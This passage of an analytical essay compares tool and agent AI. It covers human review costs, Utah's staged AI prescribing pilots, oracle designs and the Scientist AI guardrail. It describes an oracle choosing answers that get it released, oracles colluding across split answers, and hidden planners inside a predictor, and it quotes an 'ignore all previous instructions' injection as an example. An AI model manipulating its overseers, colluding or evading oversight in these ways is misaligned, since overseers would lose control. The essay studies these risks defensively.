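Each of those small steps saves somebody time. Branwen explains how much with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes in which only some parts get faster. If a human check takes a share h of the total time, and the model's part becomes s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If the check takes half the time, h is 0.5, and even an infinitely fast model only doubles the speed of the process. Suppose that a task needs ten minutes of computing and ten minutes of human review:

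| Speed of the model | Computing (minutes) | Review (minutes) | Total (minutes) | Further speed-up from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As at the start | 10 | 10 | 20 | 2 times |
| Twice as fast | 5 | 10 | 15 | 3 times |
| 10 times as fast | 1 | 10 | 11 | 11 times |
| 100 times as fast | 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 | 101 times |

The review takes ten minutes in every row, but it comes to account for nearly all the delay as the model improves. An owner therefore gains more by turning a better tool into an agent. Branwen notes that the owner may even prefer an agent that is worse in other respects if it is much cheaper or faster.

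Branwen's main example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. A firm that waited for a person to approve each trade would lose to firms that did not. But trading at that speed also leaves people little time to catch errors. In August 2012, faulty software caused the trading firm Knight Capital to lose more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, before its staff could work out what was happening.

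In chess, the quality of play mattered more than speed. When people first played with computers as partners, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters won by choosing well among the moves that several programs suggested. Human choices had improved the play until then, but from about 2007, according to Branwen, the human partner's mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

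Chess has an exact score, and a lost game hurts nobody, so players found out quickly and cheaply when the human stopped helping. Most organisations cannot find out so easily. They have to weigh a saving they can see against errors they may not see. An organisation that considers only its own costs will drop a check when

cost of the check > error rate × share of errors the check catches × loss per error

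Suppose reviewing a model's output costs $5 and catches half of all errors, each of which costs the organisation $2,000. If the model errs 1% of the time, a review prevents $10 in losses on average and is worth keeping. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, it prevents only $2, and a manager will reasonably drop it. Reviewers who see few errors also tend to catch a smaller share of them, which makes the review look less worthwhile. But if each error would cost $1 million, a review prevents $1,000 in losses on average, even at the lower error rate. This calculation also leaves out losses that fall on other people, so an organisation may drop a check that the public would want it to keep.

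Amdahl's law applies only when all work has to wait for the reviewer. People can check some work afterwards, or check a sample while the rest goes ahead. This recovers most of the speed, but reviewers then audit work instead of approving it beforehand, and an auditor usually finds the harm after it has happened. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some fields, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. In Branwen's view, people would rather arrive without driving than get good advice about which road to take.

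### Learning by acting

Branwen also argues that agents will be better at thinking, because a system that chooses its own actions can learn from fewer examples. Suppose a biologist wants to find, to within a thousandth of a gram, the dose between 0 and 1 gram at which a chemical begins to kill a plant. A system that learns from randomly chosen doses needs roughly a thousand results before some fall close enough to the threshold. A system that chooses each dose can start in the middle, see whether the plant dies, and rule out half of the range. Ten such tests are enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, the number of examples needed falls from about 1/ε to about log₂(1/ε), where ε is the precision required.

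Real problems rarely offer savings that large, but Branwen gives examples at every level of AI research. A network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to keep computing. During training, a program can pick the most informative examples, such as more cats for a network that has seen 99 dogs and one cat. Other programs can design the network. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned by predicting human players' moves, then became far stronger than any of them by playing against itself.

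A tool that learns only from records of human actions also inherits the gaps in those records. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so their data contains few examples of what happens after one, and a model trained on it may behave bizarrely in unfamiliar situations. Branwen points out that a tool could be safe in that it isn't an agent, but still be dangerous because it is stupid outside routine use.

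But most of these examples do not require the finished system to act on the world. A network that decides which words in a question deserve attention makes choices only within its own calculation, and a person can still read the answer before anything happens. AlphaGo's practice games affected nothing outside the computer. Branwen would reply that no sharp boundary separates a program from its surroundings, and that each further layer it can control makes it more capable. Even so, people can decide where that control should stop. For example, a biologist can carry out the ten tests that the program recommends, as Karnofsky proposed when critics told him that a tool would need to gather data. The program then learns just as much from each test but has to wait for the results, so for many kinds of research, the advantage of letting it run the tests itself is that it would learn faster.

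### Whether an agent can always match a tool

Branwen also offers what the essay calls a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can act as a tool by choosing to do nothing except communicate. It can therefore match a tool on any task, and do better on tasks where acting helps.

Branwen explicitly assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it should not act, and that it operates long enough for the benefits of what it learns by experimenting to outweigh the harm done along the way. Either assumption can be false. A system that advises on a rare kind of emergency might see five cases in its lifetime, and people would die while it learned by trial and error. Branwen also concedes that agents are harder to build, can take much more computing power to train, and may need more data. The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool,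 but a developer with a fixed budget can build neither, and might end up with a good tool or a mediocre agent.

Another assumption is that the score captures everything people care about. Suppose a company wants a lower electricity bill. A tool can recommend changes, and the manager rejects any that seem foolish. An agent has more options, including switching off the cooling in the server room overnight. Extra options can never lower the best available score, so the agent can cut the bill at least as much as the tool can. But if the score doesn't include damage to the servers, the best-scoring option may ruin them.

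The proof also assumes that other people treat both systems alike. A bank might let a program read its customers' accounts only because the program cannot move money. An agent that promises never to move money is not equivalent, because the bank has to trust the promise. The bank may therefore give the agent less information, which may make the agent's advice worse. The inability to act can be valuable in itself, as it is for an outside auditor who cannot sign the company's cheques.

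The proof gives good reason to expect that the most capable systems will be agents on well-measured tasks that allow plenty of practice. It gives little guidance about tasks where practice is dangerous or the score is incomplete, which is where the choice between a tool and an agent matters most for safety.

### Drexler's alternative

Karnofsky had expected tools to be the default because nearly all software could already run as a tool. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later gave a more detailed account of how AI could become extremely capable without a unified agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed a model called comprehensive AI services. A service is a system that performs a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft part. Services become comprehensive when they include one that develops new services.

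Drexler argued that AI research consists of separate tasks, such as proposing algorithms, writing code and testing the results, and that developers can automate each with a separate system. AI technology can then improve faster and faster without the single self-rewriting agent that many writers had assumed would be the fastest route. No program in the process has to modify itself or have a goal for the world. The development systems also remain separate from the products they create, so people can inspect and test a product before anyone uses it.

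In Drexler's account of engineering design, one component discusses with the client what to build. Another translates the discussion into technical requirements. A third generates possible designs, simulates them and scores them against the requirements, and a person chooses among the results. Each component has a limited job, and developers can check one against another or replace it with a competing version. A single agent that did everything would have to perform the same tasks internally, where nobody could examine them separately. Drexler therefore concluded that self-modifying general agents offer no compelling practical advantage.

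Drexler agreed that competition would push people to let AI control fast decisions, such as those in missile defence and financial trading. He expected people to keep control of large strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader short of time can pick one of them. Drexler also thought people could guide and monitor AI research without slowing it, because their supervision does not have to be a step inside the research loop.

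This is a good answer to Amdahl's law when one human decision governs a lot of automated work. An official who spends a week choosing a ten-year plan adds very little delay. The answer is weaker for medium-sized decisions, like approving a loan or merging a change into a program, because there are too many for people to consider each one carefully, yet they are too important to ignore.

Drexler's services include agents with bounded tasks, such as driving a car or caring for a patient. He considers it unnecessary only to build one general agent that pursues its own aims across every field. He acknowledges that advanced services would make such an agent easier to create, and that because so many people want one, it will probably appear "unless actively prevented". The services model is therefore a possible path, but following it may require deliberate restrictions of the kind some people now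 propose to write into law.

### How the predictions turned out

In 2023, eleven years after Karnofsky's proposal, Ben West asked online whether anyone could yet judge the forecast. One person credited Karnofsky with something like an early glimpse of generative AI, but thought Branwen's prediction was proving more accurate, since people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could. Another thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because single systems had become much more general than supporters of tool AI expected but remained much less like agents than their critics expected. This person had assumed that a system would need agency to become so capable.

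In a third reply, the writer expected agents by default, and promised to admit a serious error if the most general systems were still "basically autocomplete" after five more years and nobody had coordinated to hold agents back. The deadline is in 2028, but general systems have already moved beyond autocomplete. By late 2026, companies were selling agents that carry out long series of actions without a person in the loop, and software developers in particular had come to rely on them.

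The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the computing power of AI chips grew 2.6 times, according to an estimate by Jason Li. The estimate was published in November 2026 and summarised in *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. These figures suggest that each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. The estimate comes from chip sales and an index of how well the chips perform, so it measures how many agents people could run, not how many they did run. The same chips can also serve ordinary chatbots. The estimate is therefore good evidence of the capacity to run many more agents, but weaker evidence of demand for them.

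Karnofsky was right that tools would come before agents. The first AI systems with broad abilities were tools in nearly his sense, and for several years most people used them by typing a question and reading the reply. According to *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he had hoped that such tools would help researchers test an agent's goals safely before anyone built the agent. But he wrongly thought that few people would be tempted to turn a tool into an agent. With GPT-3, people did so within weeks.

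Branwen was right that tools would develop into agents, and probably right about the economic reason. The argument about learning has a more mixed record. GPT-3 and its immediate successors acquired their general abilities by passively predicting text rather than by choosing their own experiments. Developers later made models much better at mathematics and programming by letting them attempt problems and rewarding success. That supports Branwen, though much of this practice takes place in closed test environments and also makes the models better tools.

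Drexler's predictions have also proved partly correct. Companies train a model, test it, and sell it for particular tasks, and the model does not rewrite itself while customers use it. AI speeds up AI research mostly by doing pieces of the work, much as Drexler described. But Drexler's services model relied on many specialised components, and companies found it easier to train one general model that translates, programs and gives medical advice. This weakens Drexler's hope that independent systems would check one another, because different companies' models often make the same mistakes.

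### A human check withdrawn in stages

Utah is an unusually clear example of a tool becoming an agent, because the state set out the steps in advance. In January 2026 it agreed to let Doctronic's system renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. A physician had to verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the system could send prescriptions directly to pharmacies, with about 10% checked at random, as Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains.

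In March the state allowed another company, Legion Health, to automate renewals of some psychiatric drugs. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, that system could not diagnose anyone, change a dose or start a treatment. In October, the state approved a pilot in which an AI does start treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that a system from Nolla Health may issue new prescriptions for acne, from a short list of products for the skin, under three stages of review:

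| Patients | What the physician does | What the system is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before it takes effect | A tool |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | An agent with a full audit |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | An agent with a partial audit |

The model doesn't have to change between patient 100 and patient 101. The schedule also follows Karnofsky's advice to automate more only after many good rounds.

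Whether 100 patients amount to many good rounds depends on how rare the feared errors are. If reviewers find no serious error in n independent cases, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, the rate could still be as high as one serious error in every 34 prescriptions after a perfect record with 100 patients, or one in every 167 after a perfect record with 500. An error that occurs once in a thousand prescriptions has only a 39% chance of appearing among the first 500 patients. The early stages can reveal a system that is often wrong but can't show that dangerous errors are rare.

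Random checks find recurring faults slowly. With a 10% sample, like the one for Doctronic's renewals, each faulty prescription has a 90% chance of not being reviewed. The same fault has to occur seven times before a reviewer is more likely than not to have seen it. Sampling is still useful because a system that serves thousands of people will repeat its faults, and correcting a fault protects everyone who comes later, though not the first few patients.

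Cost helps explain why the checks cannot stay as they were. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. If a doctor's time costs $120 an hour, two and a half minutes of review would use up the monthly fee. Patients get some benefit in return for the lost review, because many would otherwise wait weeks for an appointment or go untreated, and doctors also make prescribing mistakes.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained to the state's AI office that it had learned of the Doctronic pilot agreement only after it was made. The board strongly recommended suspending the programme, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot already included many guardrails and that the department looked forward to involving the board more in vetting this pilot and later ones.

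Acne is a sensible place to try such a schedule because the products go on the skin, and a poor choice usually causes irritation that stops when the patient stops using them. Renewals for diabetes and high blood pressure are a harder case, even though a human doctor chose the drug. The patient's kidneys may have deteriorated since the last appointment, or another doctor may have added a medicine that interacts with the old one. Such problems are uncommon in any group of 250 renewals, and a patient who feels well may have no reason to mention them.

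## Designing a system with no stake in what its answers cause

Utah's schedule relies on physicians to catch the system's errors, but later removes most of their checks. Some researchers have looked for a protection that does not depend on the reader, by trying to design a system that gains nothing from what its answers cause. Such a system has no incentive to choose answers for their effect on people. It can still be wrong, but nothing in its training favours errors that push readers in a particular direction.

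### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed two oracle designs in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. As a worst case, they assumed that the oracle was arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it from its restrictions, which would earn it the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle would give that answer.

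One of their designs, the counterfactual oracle, works as follows:

1. The oracle produces a forecast, o, of some quantity F, such as a company's profit.
2. With a small probability, the forecast stays hidden from everyone. An automatic system waits for the outcome, scores the forecast and pays the reward.
3. Otherwise, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then read the forecast.

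The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the forecast stays hidden and 0 if people read it. S is a proper scoring rule, such as minus the squared error, −(F − o)². The oracle does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads the forecast. Manipulating readers earns it nothing, because it has already received its zero by the time they see the answer. The oracle must not know in advance which forecasts will stay hidden, or it would have no reason to make the others accurate.

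Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on invented companies. Suppose one of them will earn 6 if no forecast appears. A published forecast influences investors and customers, so the profit becomes 70% of 6 plus 60% of the forecast:

| Forecast | Profit if published | Error if published | Error if hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

A forecast of 10.5 is the fixed point, meaning that it comes true if published, so it would get a perfect score if the designers scored published forecasts. The counterfactual oracle reports 6 because it is scored only on hidden forecasts. In an experiment with 26 such companies, a small neural network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

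The oracle therefore predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, while most readers want to know what will happen once it is published. Publishing the forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, and correcting it to 7.8 before publishing leads to a profit of 8.88. But sometimes people need the oracle's prediction. In the earlier Covid-19 example, where no published forecast can be accurate, a counterfactual oracle would report that the wave is certain if nobody reads the forecast. The officials would then impose distancing and prevent it.

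The drawback is that people sometimes have to go without an answer. If the question is whether a river will flood, the town gets no warning in a hidden episode. The operators can't ask a second oracle instead, because the first might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. They can make hidden episodes rarer, but the oracle learns only from them. If 1% of forecasts stay hidden, the oracle must answer about 100,000 questions to learn from 1,000 of them.

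The design also works only for questions that a machine can score without human help. An oracle asked whether a treatment works has a reason to answer truthfully only if doctors test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. Requests for designs are harder, since a machine would have to build and judge something that nobody is allowed to see. The argument also fails if the oracle can influence the automatic scorer.

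### Choosing from a short list

The low-bandwidth oracle picks its answer from a list that people have judged safe. In the extreme case, it can say only yes or no. People read the answer immediately and can act on it before the operators score it. For a question about which of N shares will do best over the next week, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

R = (N − r) / (N − 1)

where r is the chosen share's final rank. With five shares, the best earns 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst 0.

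This design can handle some questions that no automatic system could score. For example, a funder deciding which research project deserves money could fund both the oracle's recommendation and a project chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better judges think the recommended project turned out. Letting judges rely on their own opinion makes the design more useful, but it also gives the oracle a reason to recommend projects that impress them, which is the incentive behind sycophancy.

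The list does not prevent self-fulfilling answers either. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it.

A single bad entry in the list can defeat the whole design, under the pessimistic assumption that the oracle will find any listed answer that leads to its release. People can inspect all 32 answers that five bits can encode, but twenty bits can encode more than a million. Designers could instead allow every message below some maximum length, but they would have to guess how short a dangerous message can be.

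Linking questions causes a similar failure. Suppose the designers trust any five-bit message, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each half is safe alone, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. The oracles cannot cooperate if the designers score the first half before requesting the second, but if the designers can score only the complete answer, both oracles gain by jointly producing a dangerous message. A single oracle that seeks reward over a series of questions could likewise spread such a message across its answers. Each question, including its reward, therefore has to finish before the next begins, and few conversations with a chatbot could meet that condition.

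Both designs assume that the oracle seeks the reward the designers wrote down, and only for the current question. A trained system might instead learn a goal that produced good answers during training but leads to different behaviour later, in which case the formulas would offer no protection.

### A predictor without a goal

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed to avoid training a system with a goal in the first place. Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build an alternative to today's leading models, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

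In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances" (the actions open to a system). The Scientist AI would have as much intelligence as possible and little of the other two.

The 2025 proposal includes a partial answer to Branwen's argument that agents learn faster because they choose their own experiments. The Scientist AI would keep several rival theories and suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between them. People would run those experiments, like the biologist in the earlier example.

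The proposal also adapts the counterfactual oracle by letting users ask for an event's probability in a hypothetical world where the AI's answer has no influence. The system would not have to withhold a flood warning from anyone, but nobody could observe the hypothetical world to check the answer. If the hypothetical contradicts what the system has learned, the system assigns it a probability of zero. Calculating the event's probability given that hypothetical then requires dividing zero by zero, so any answer fits the training objective. Bengio and colleagues suggested that a second copy of the system judge whether releasing the first copy's answer would do harm.

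The 2025 proposal used no equations. Bengio and colleagues turned it into a mathematical framework in the July 2026 version of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The framework has four main parts: a way of recording sources, a predictor, a restriction on training, and a guardrail.

### Recording who said what

The process starts with a step that Bengio and colleagues call contextualization, which converts raw text into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, computation results, and proven theorems become facts. Nearly everything else becomes a claim with a source. For example, a flat-earth website's statement that the Earth is accelerating upward becomes a record that the website published that claim in a given year.

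The predictor learns to explain why someone wrote a text, instead of learning to continue it and so to imitate the writer's goals. For every claim, the design requires the predictor to consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation for why it was written.

The predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement after an ideal reasoner has updated its starting beliefs on all the data. Suppose the reasoner gives a new drug a 50% chance of working, and then the manufacturer announces that it works. If the manufacturer would say so 95% of the time when a drug works and 80% of the time when it does not, the probability rises only to 54%. An independent laboratory then also reports success. If it would do so for 90% of working drugs and 10% of useless ones, the probability rises to 91%. A system that ignored the source of each report would have given the two equal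 weight.

Given fixed starting beliefs and data, each valid question has one correct probability, and the predictor should get closer to it with more computing power. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest because its answers do not depend on what they will cause. It can still be mistaken if the data are poor.

The system can also explain its answers. A component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements relevant to a question, and the predictor estimates the probability of each and combines the results. People can then inspect the statements as well as the final estimate.

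LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* predicts that separating facts from claims will protect against some familiar tricks. If a document contains the words "ignore all previous instructions", the system records that someone wrote them and has no reason to obey. But the 2026 paper only lists requirements for separating the two and gives no algorithm. Any real version would have to decide what counts as a measurement across an enormous number of sources, and a table of results in a fraudulent paper looks much like one in an honest paper. Treating doubtful records as claims reduces the risk, but a false record accepted as a fact becomes part of the evidence for judging everything else.

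### Training that ignores consequences

In consequence-invariant training, the effects of a model's deployed answers never influence developers' choice of model. This applies to the training score, each adjustment of the network, and the choice between saved versions. It would forbid training on users' thumbs-up clicks or choosing a version because users liked it in an A/B test.

The predictor can still forecast consequences. LawZero contrasts this with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match, then loses on purpose to make the prediction accurate. A predictor trained only to explain a fixed set of records gets no reward for making its predictions come true.

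Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically. They consider every way of exchanging future events that leaves the past and the starting probabilities unchanged. Consequence-invariant training treats two predictors alike if they differ only by such an exchange. In their example, a marker moves left or right at random, and published forecasts influence its direction. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the marker towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it equally towards −5. It could still steer the marker towards 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 in place. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which they do not analyse. They also concede that outsiders would find the property hard to test.

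The restriction applies to one training run at a time. Developers can add outcomes from after deployment to the data for the next run, so a later predictor could still learn from self-fulfilling forecasts like those in the hospital cases. The restriction also does not apply to customers, who may still favour a predictor that makes its own forecasts come true.

The design handles self-fulfilling forecasts outside the predictor, in ordinary code that developers can inspect. This code looks for a forecast q that satisfies

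q = the predictor's estimate, given that the system releases q

In the earlier bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. The code can choose among them by a written rule, such as publishing the forecast with the least predicted harm, which here is 10%. If no accurate forecast exists, the code can publish one that is nearly accurate. The system still influences the bank, but people can read the rule and object to it.

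### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the system estimates the probability of a harm that its designers have specified, both with and without the release. It withholds the answer if

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ α

where α is a threshold chosen by the designers, and the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)).

In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause the specified harm, so the system returns "noprediction" instead of the figure. The guardrail uses log-odds, which makes it sensitive to rare disasters, because a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 counts as much as a rise from 1% to about 9%.

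The guardrail addresses part of the problem in Wentworth's fusion story because it checks every answer for harm, even if the user never thinks to ask about it. But it checks only for the harm its designers specified, and it can miss that harm if the predictor lacks the knowledge needed to forecast it. Bengio and colleagues also assume that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which is wrong when someone urgently needs to know whether a child has swallowed something poisonous.

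Small risks can add up too. If each of 100 answers raises the odds of a disaster by 5%, just under the threshold, and the effects multiply, the odds end up about 130 times higher. The paper therefore needs a separate assumption that the total risk from all released answers stays within a limit, even when the predictor's probabilities are ideal.

### What the safety theorem says

The guardrail relies on the predictor it is meant to check. If the predictor underestimates harm, the guardrail releases answers it should withhold. The paper's main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a predictor that underestimates harm badly enough to be dangerous. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it, even with the guardrail, raises the log-odds of the specified harm above a set limit.

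Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands according to how far their training scores are from ideal. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. Training can multiply that share by at most C within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

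Once we accept these definitions and a finite value for C, the proof takes only a few lines. It is harder to show that both numbers are small. The paper says developers cannot directly compute either one in practice, so it argues for this informally.

It argues that R is small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. Suppose the predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. The chatbot might have to get 100 harmful replies past the guardrail for each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors in a band would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. C should be small because consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for causing harm, so it could favour the dangerous ones only by accident.

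The example is much less reassuring if the mistakes have a common cause. Suppose one predictor in a thousand has learned that a certain style of gradual persuasion is harmless. That predictor would misjudge all 10,000 replies, so one predictor in a thousand would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues state that the theorem does not assume independence, and acknowledge that their estimate of rarity can fail if the harmful errors lie in directions where predictors commonly vary. Neural networks often make the same mistake in many similar cases, so this seems to be the main weakness in the argument.

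One proposal is for researchers to search for dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

The theorem also assumes that nobody has chosen the data or the starting beliefs to produce a harmful predictor. It measures danger by the probabilities an ideal reasoner would calculate from the data, so if the data contain no sign of a hazard, a predictor could contribute to a real disaster without counting as dangerous.

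A simpler result holds even if C is not small. With enough computing power, the predictor's probabilities approach the ideal ones, and deploying it is then safe if deploying the ideal predictor would be. The result does not specify how much computing power is enough, and it does not cover predictors that developers deploy with less.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) does not cover harm from people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor, from isolated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or from agents built around the predictor. It also leaves open whether its result holds when several predictors interact. For these reasons, the paper presents its argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions rather than an absolute guarantee.

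### Objections and replies

One objection is that a hidden planner could develop inside the predictor even if training never rewards one. Bengio and colleagues replied in 2025 that a theory with a hidden agenda needs a longer description, and the predictor's starting beliefs favour short descriptions. Ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable. But this argument covers only the theories the predictor considers, and a neural network can also contain processes that none of its stated theories describe. The 2026 paper replies that a dangerous process would have to appear in the Explainer's statements or else cause many coordinated errors, which the training score penalises. It admits that the predictor may hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

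The predictor might also learn to treat "X is true" as if it meant "people say X", since most of its data would be claims. Bengio and colleagues expect the truth of a claim to usually explain the data better, because one fact can account for many people's statements as well as the results of measurements and experiments. This is plausible for the boiling point of water, where people who are wrong can find out, but less so for a popular belief that nobody has tested. The researchers suggest checking whether the predictor gives different answers to "Is X true?" and "Do people say X?" when it should.

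Competition is a more practical difficulty. The full design would train the predictor from scratch, because a model that begins by imitating people may already have acquired human-like drives. Developers would therefore give up their existing models and much of the training that makes them useful as agents. Bengio and colleagues reply that separate code could still run searches and use other tools while the guardrail checks its actions. They concede that the theory would no longer apply if the predictor were trained on the results of its own actions.

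Users could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, acting on its answers, and reporting the results, as scaffolding does with a language model. Bengio and colleagues pointed this out in 2025, and their proposal therefore also calls for security measures and laws.

Some of these weaknesses require checks that do not depend on the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Scientist AI with partly independent controls. If an agent proposed a software patch, for example, the predictor could estimate the patch's likely harm before the agent installed it, and separate checks could catch some of the predictor's mistakes.

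No experiment has yet settled any of these disputes. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no results from a trained predictor. Its one experimental paper found that existing language models can detect, often perfectly, when researchers disturb their internal calculations. This may matter for safety if models can use such signs to recognise that they are in training, but it does not test the Scientist AI. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help it train and evaluate the Scientist AI's main components at scale.

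### What each design protects against

The table assumes that developers build each design as described. For the Scientist AI, it also assumes that the conversion of sources works.

| Route to harm | Counterfactual oracle | Low-bandwidth oracle | Scientist AI with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences nobody asked about | Leaves open | Reduces, because short answers can't contain a dangerous design | Reduces, for harms the designers specified |
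| Answers chosen for their effect on the reader | Blocks, if the scorer is secure and episodes are separate | Reduces, if every listed answer is safe | Reduces, by removing the reward for influence |
| Predictions that change events | Blocks the incentive, but published forecasts still have effects | Leaves open | Reduces, through written rules for choosing forecasts |
| Malicious users | Leaves open | Reduces, by limiting what they can learn | Reduces, but the theorem excludes misuse |
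| Unchecked reliance and shared advice | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open, though stated probabilities may encourage caution |
| Conversion into an agent | Leaves open | Leaves open, if the list contains actions | Leaves open |

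## Limiting AI to tools by law, and how much safety that buys

None of those designs prevents a customer from connecting the system to software that acts on its answers, but a law might. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, proposes one in detail in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that governments should forbid AI systems that combine three properties to a high degree and encourage powerful systems that lack at least one of them.

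### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Autonomy is how independently a system acts, generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do, and intelligence is how well it does them. Aguirre thinks people are so effective because they have all three at once. A machine that matched or exceeded the best experts on all three could replace people wholesale, and he expects that nobody could control it. If a system lacks one of the properties, people still have to supply it:

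| What the system lacks | Aguirre's example | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| High intelligence | A trustworthy but limited personal assistant | Expert work |
| Generality | A self-driving car | Everything except the driving |
| Autonomy | A highly capable general system that is passive | Every action |

Aguirre calls all of these "Tool AI", as long as people can control them. Only the passive system is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because the car acts without anyone's approval and the assistant may too.

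He does not consider the permitted systems safe by default. He compares them to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but controllable, and AGI to a pet tiger. He would also regulate some narrow, passive systems, such as one with expert knowledge of viruses, more strictly than others.

### Caps, liability and licences

Aguirre proposes four measures:

1. Companies report how much computing they use for any model that exceeds 10^25 operations in total or 10^18 operations per second.
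2. Governments cap the computing behind any AI output, initially at 10^27 operations in total and 10^20 per second.
3. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence become strictly liable for the harm they cause.
4. Regulators license powerful systems. At the lowest level, developers only notify the regulator. At the highest, they must give numerical safety guarantees before they start building.

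In early 2025, developers used about 10^25 to 10^26 operations to train a leading model, so the cap left some room for growth. Governments could enforce the cap through advanced chips, because only a few companies make them. Each chip can hold a secret key for signing messages. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that returns a signed reply within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of whoever sent the request. A chip could also require a new licence after a set amount of computing, so a regulator could shut it down by withholding the next one.

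Better algorithms would weaken the caps. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, requirements would fall about a hundredfold in five years, so a system that needs 10^29 operations today would fit under a cap of 10^27. Aguirre accepts that governments may have to lower the caps or replace them, and that caps at the proposed level would do more to prevent superintelligence (AI far beyond human experts) than to prevent AGI.

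Much of the constraint on systems near the AGI threshold would therefore come from liability. Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person has to show that a company was at fault. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful, as companies that transport explosives already must. A developer could move from strict liability back to ordinary negligence law, a "safe harbour", by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, or that its safety guarantees are strong enough.

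Suppose an agent would earn its developer $50 million a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. If victims can prove fault in only one case in five, the developer expects to pay $20 million a year and releases the agent. Under strict liability it expects to pay $100 million a year, so it does better to remove the agent's power to act and claim the safe harbour. But if the developer would go bankrupt after paying $1 billion, it expects to pay only $10 million a year, and strict liability no longer deters it. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong way to prevent the largest disasters, so he adds licensing, court orders to halt dangerous work and, in some cases, criminal liability for individuals.

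### Whether rival countries would stop

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre and others, made a strategic case for tool AI in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He was replying to people who want a coalition of democracies to build powerful AI before China does. Tegmark argues that developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so both sides lose if either one builds it. He therefore calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser.

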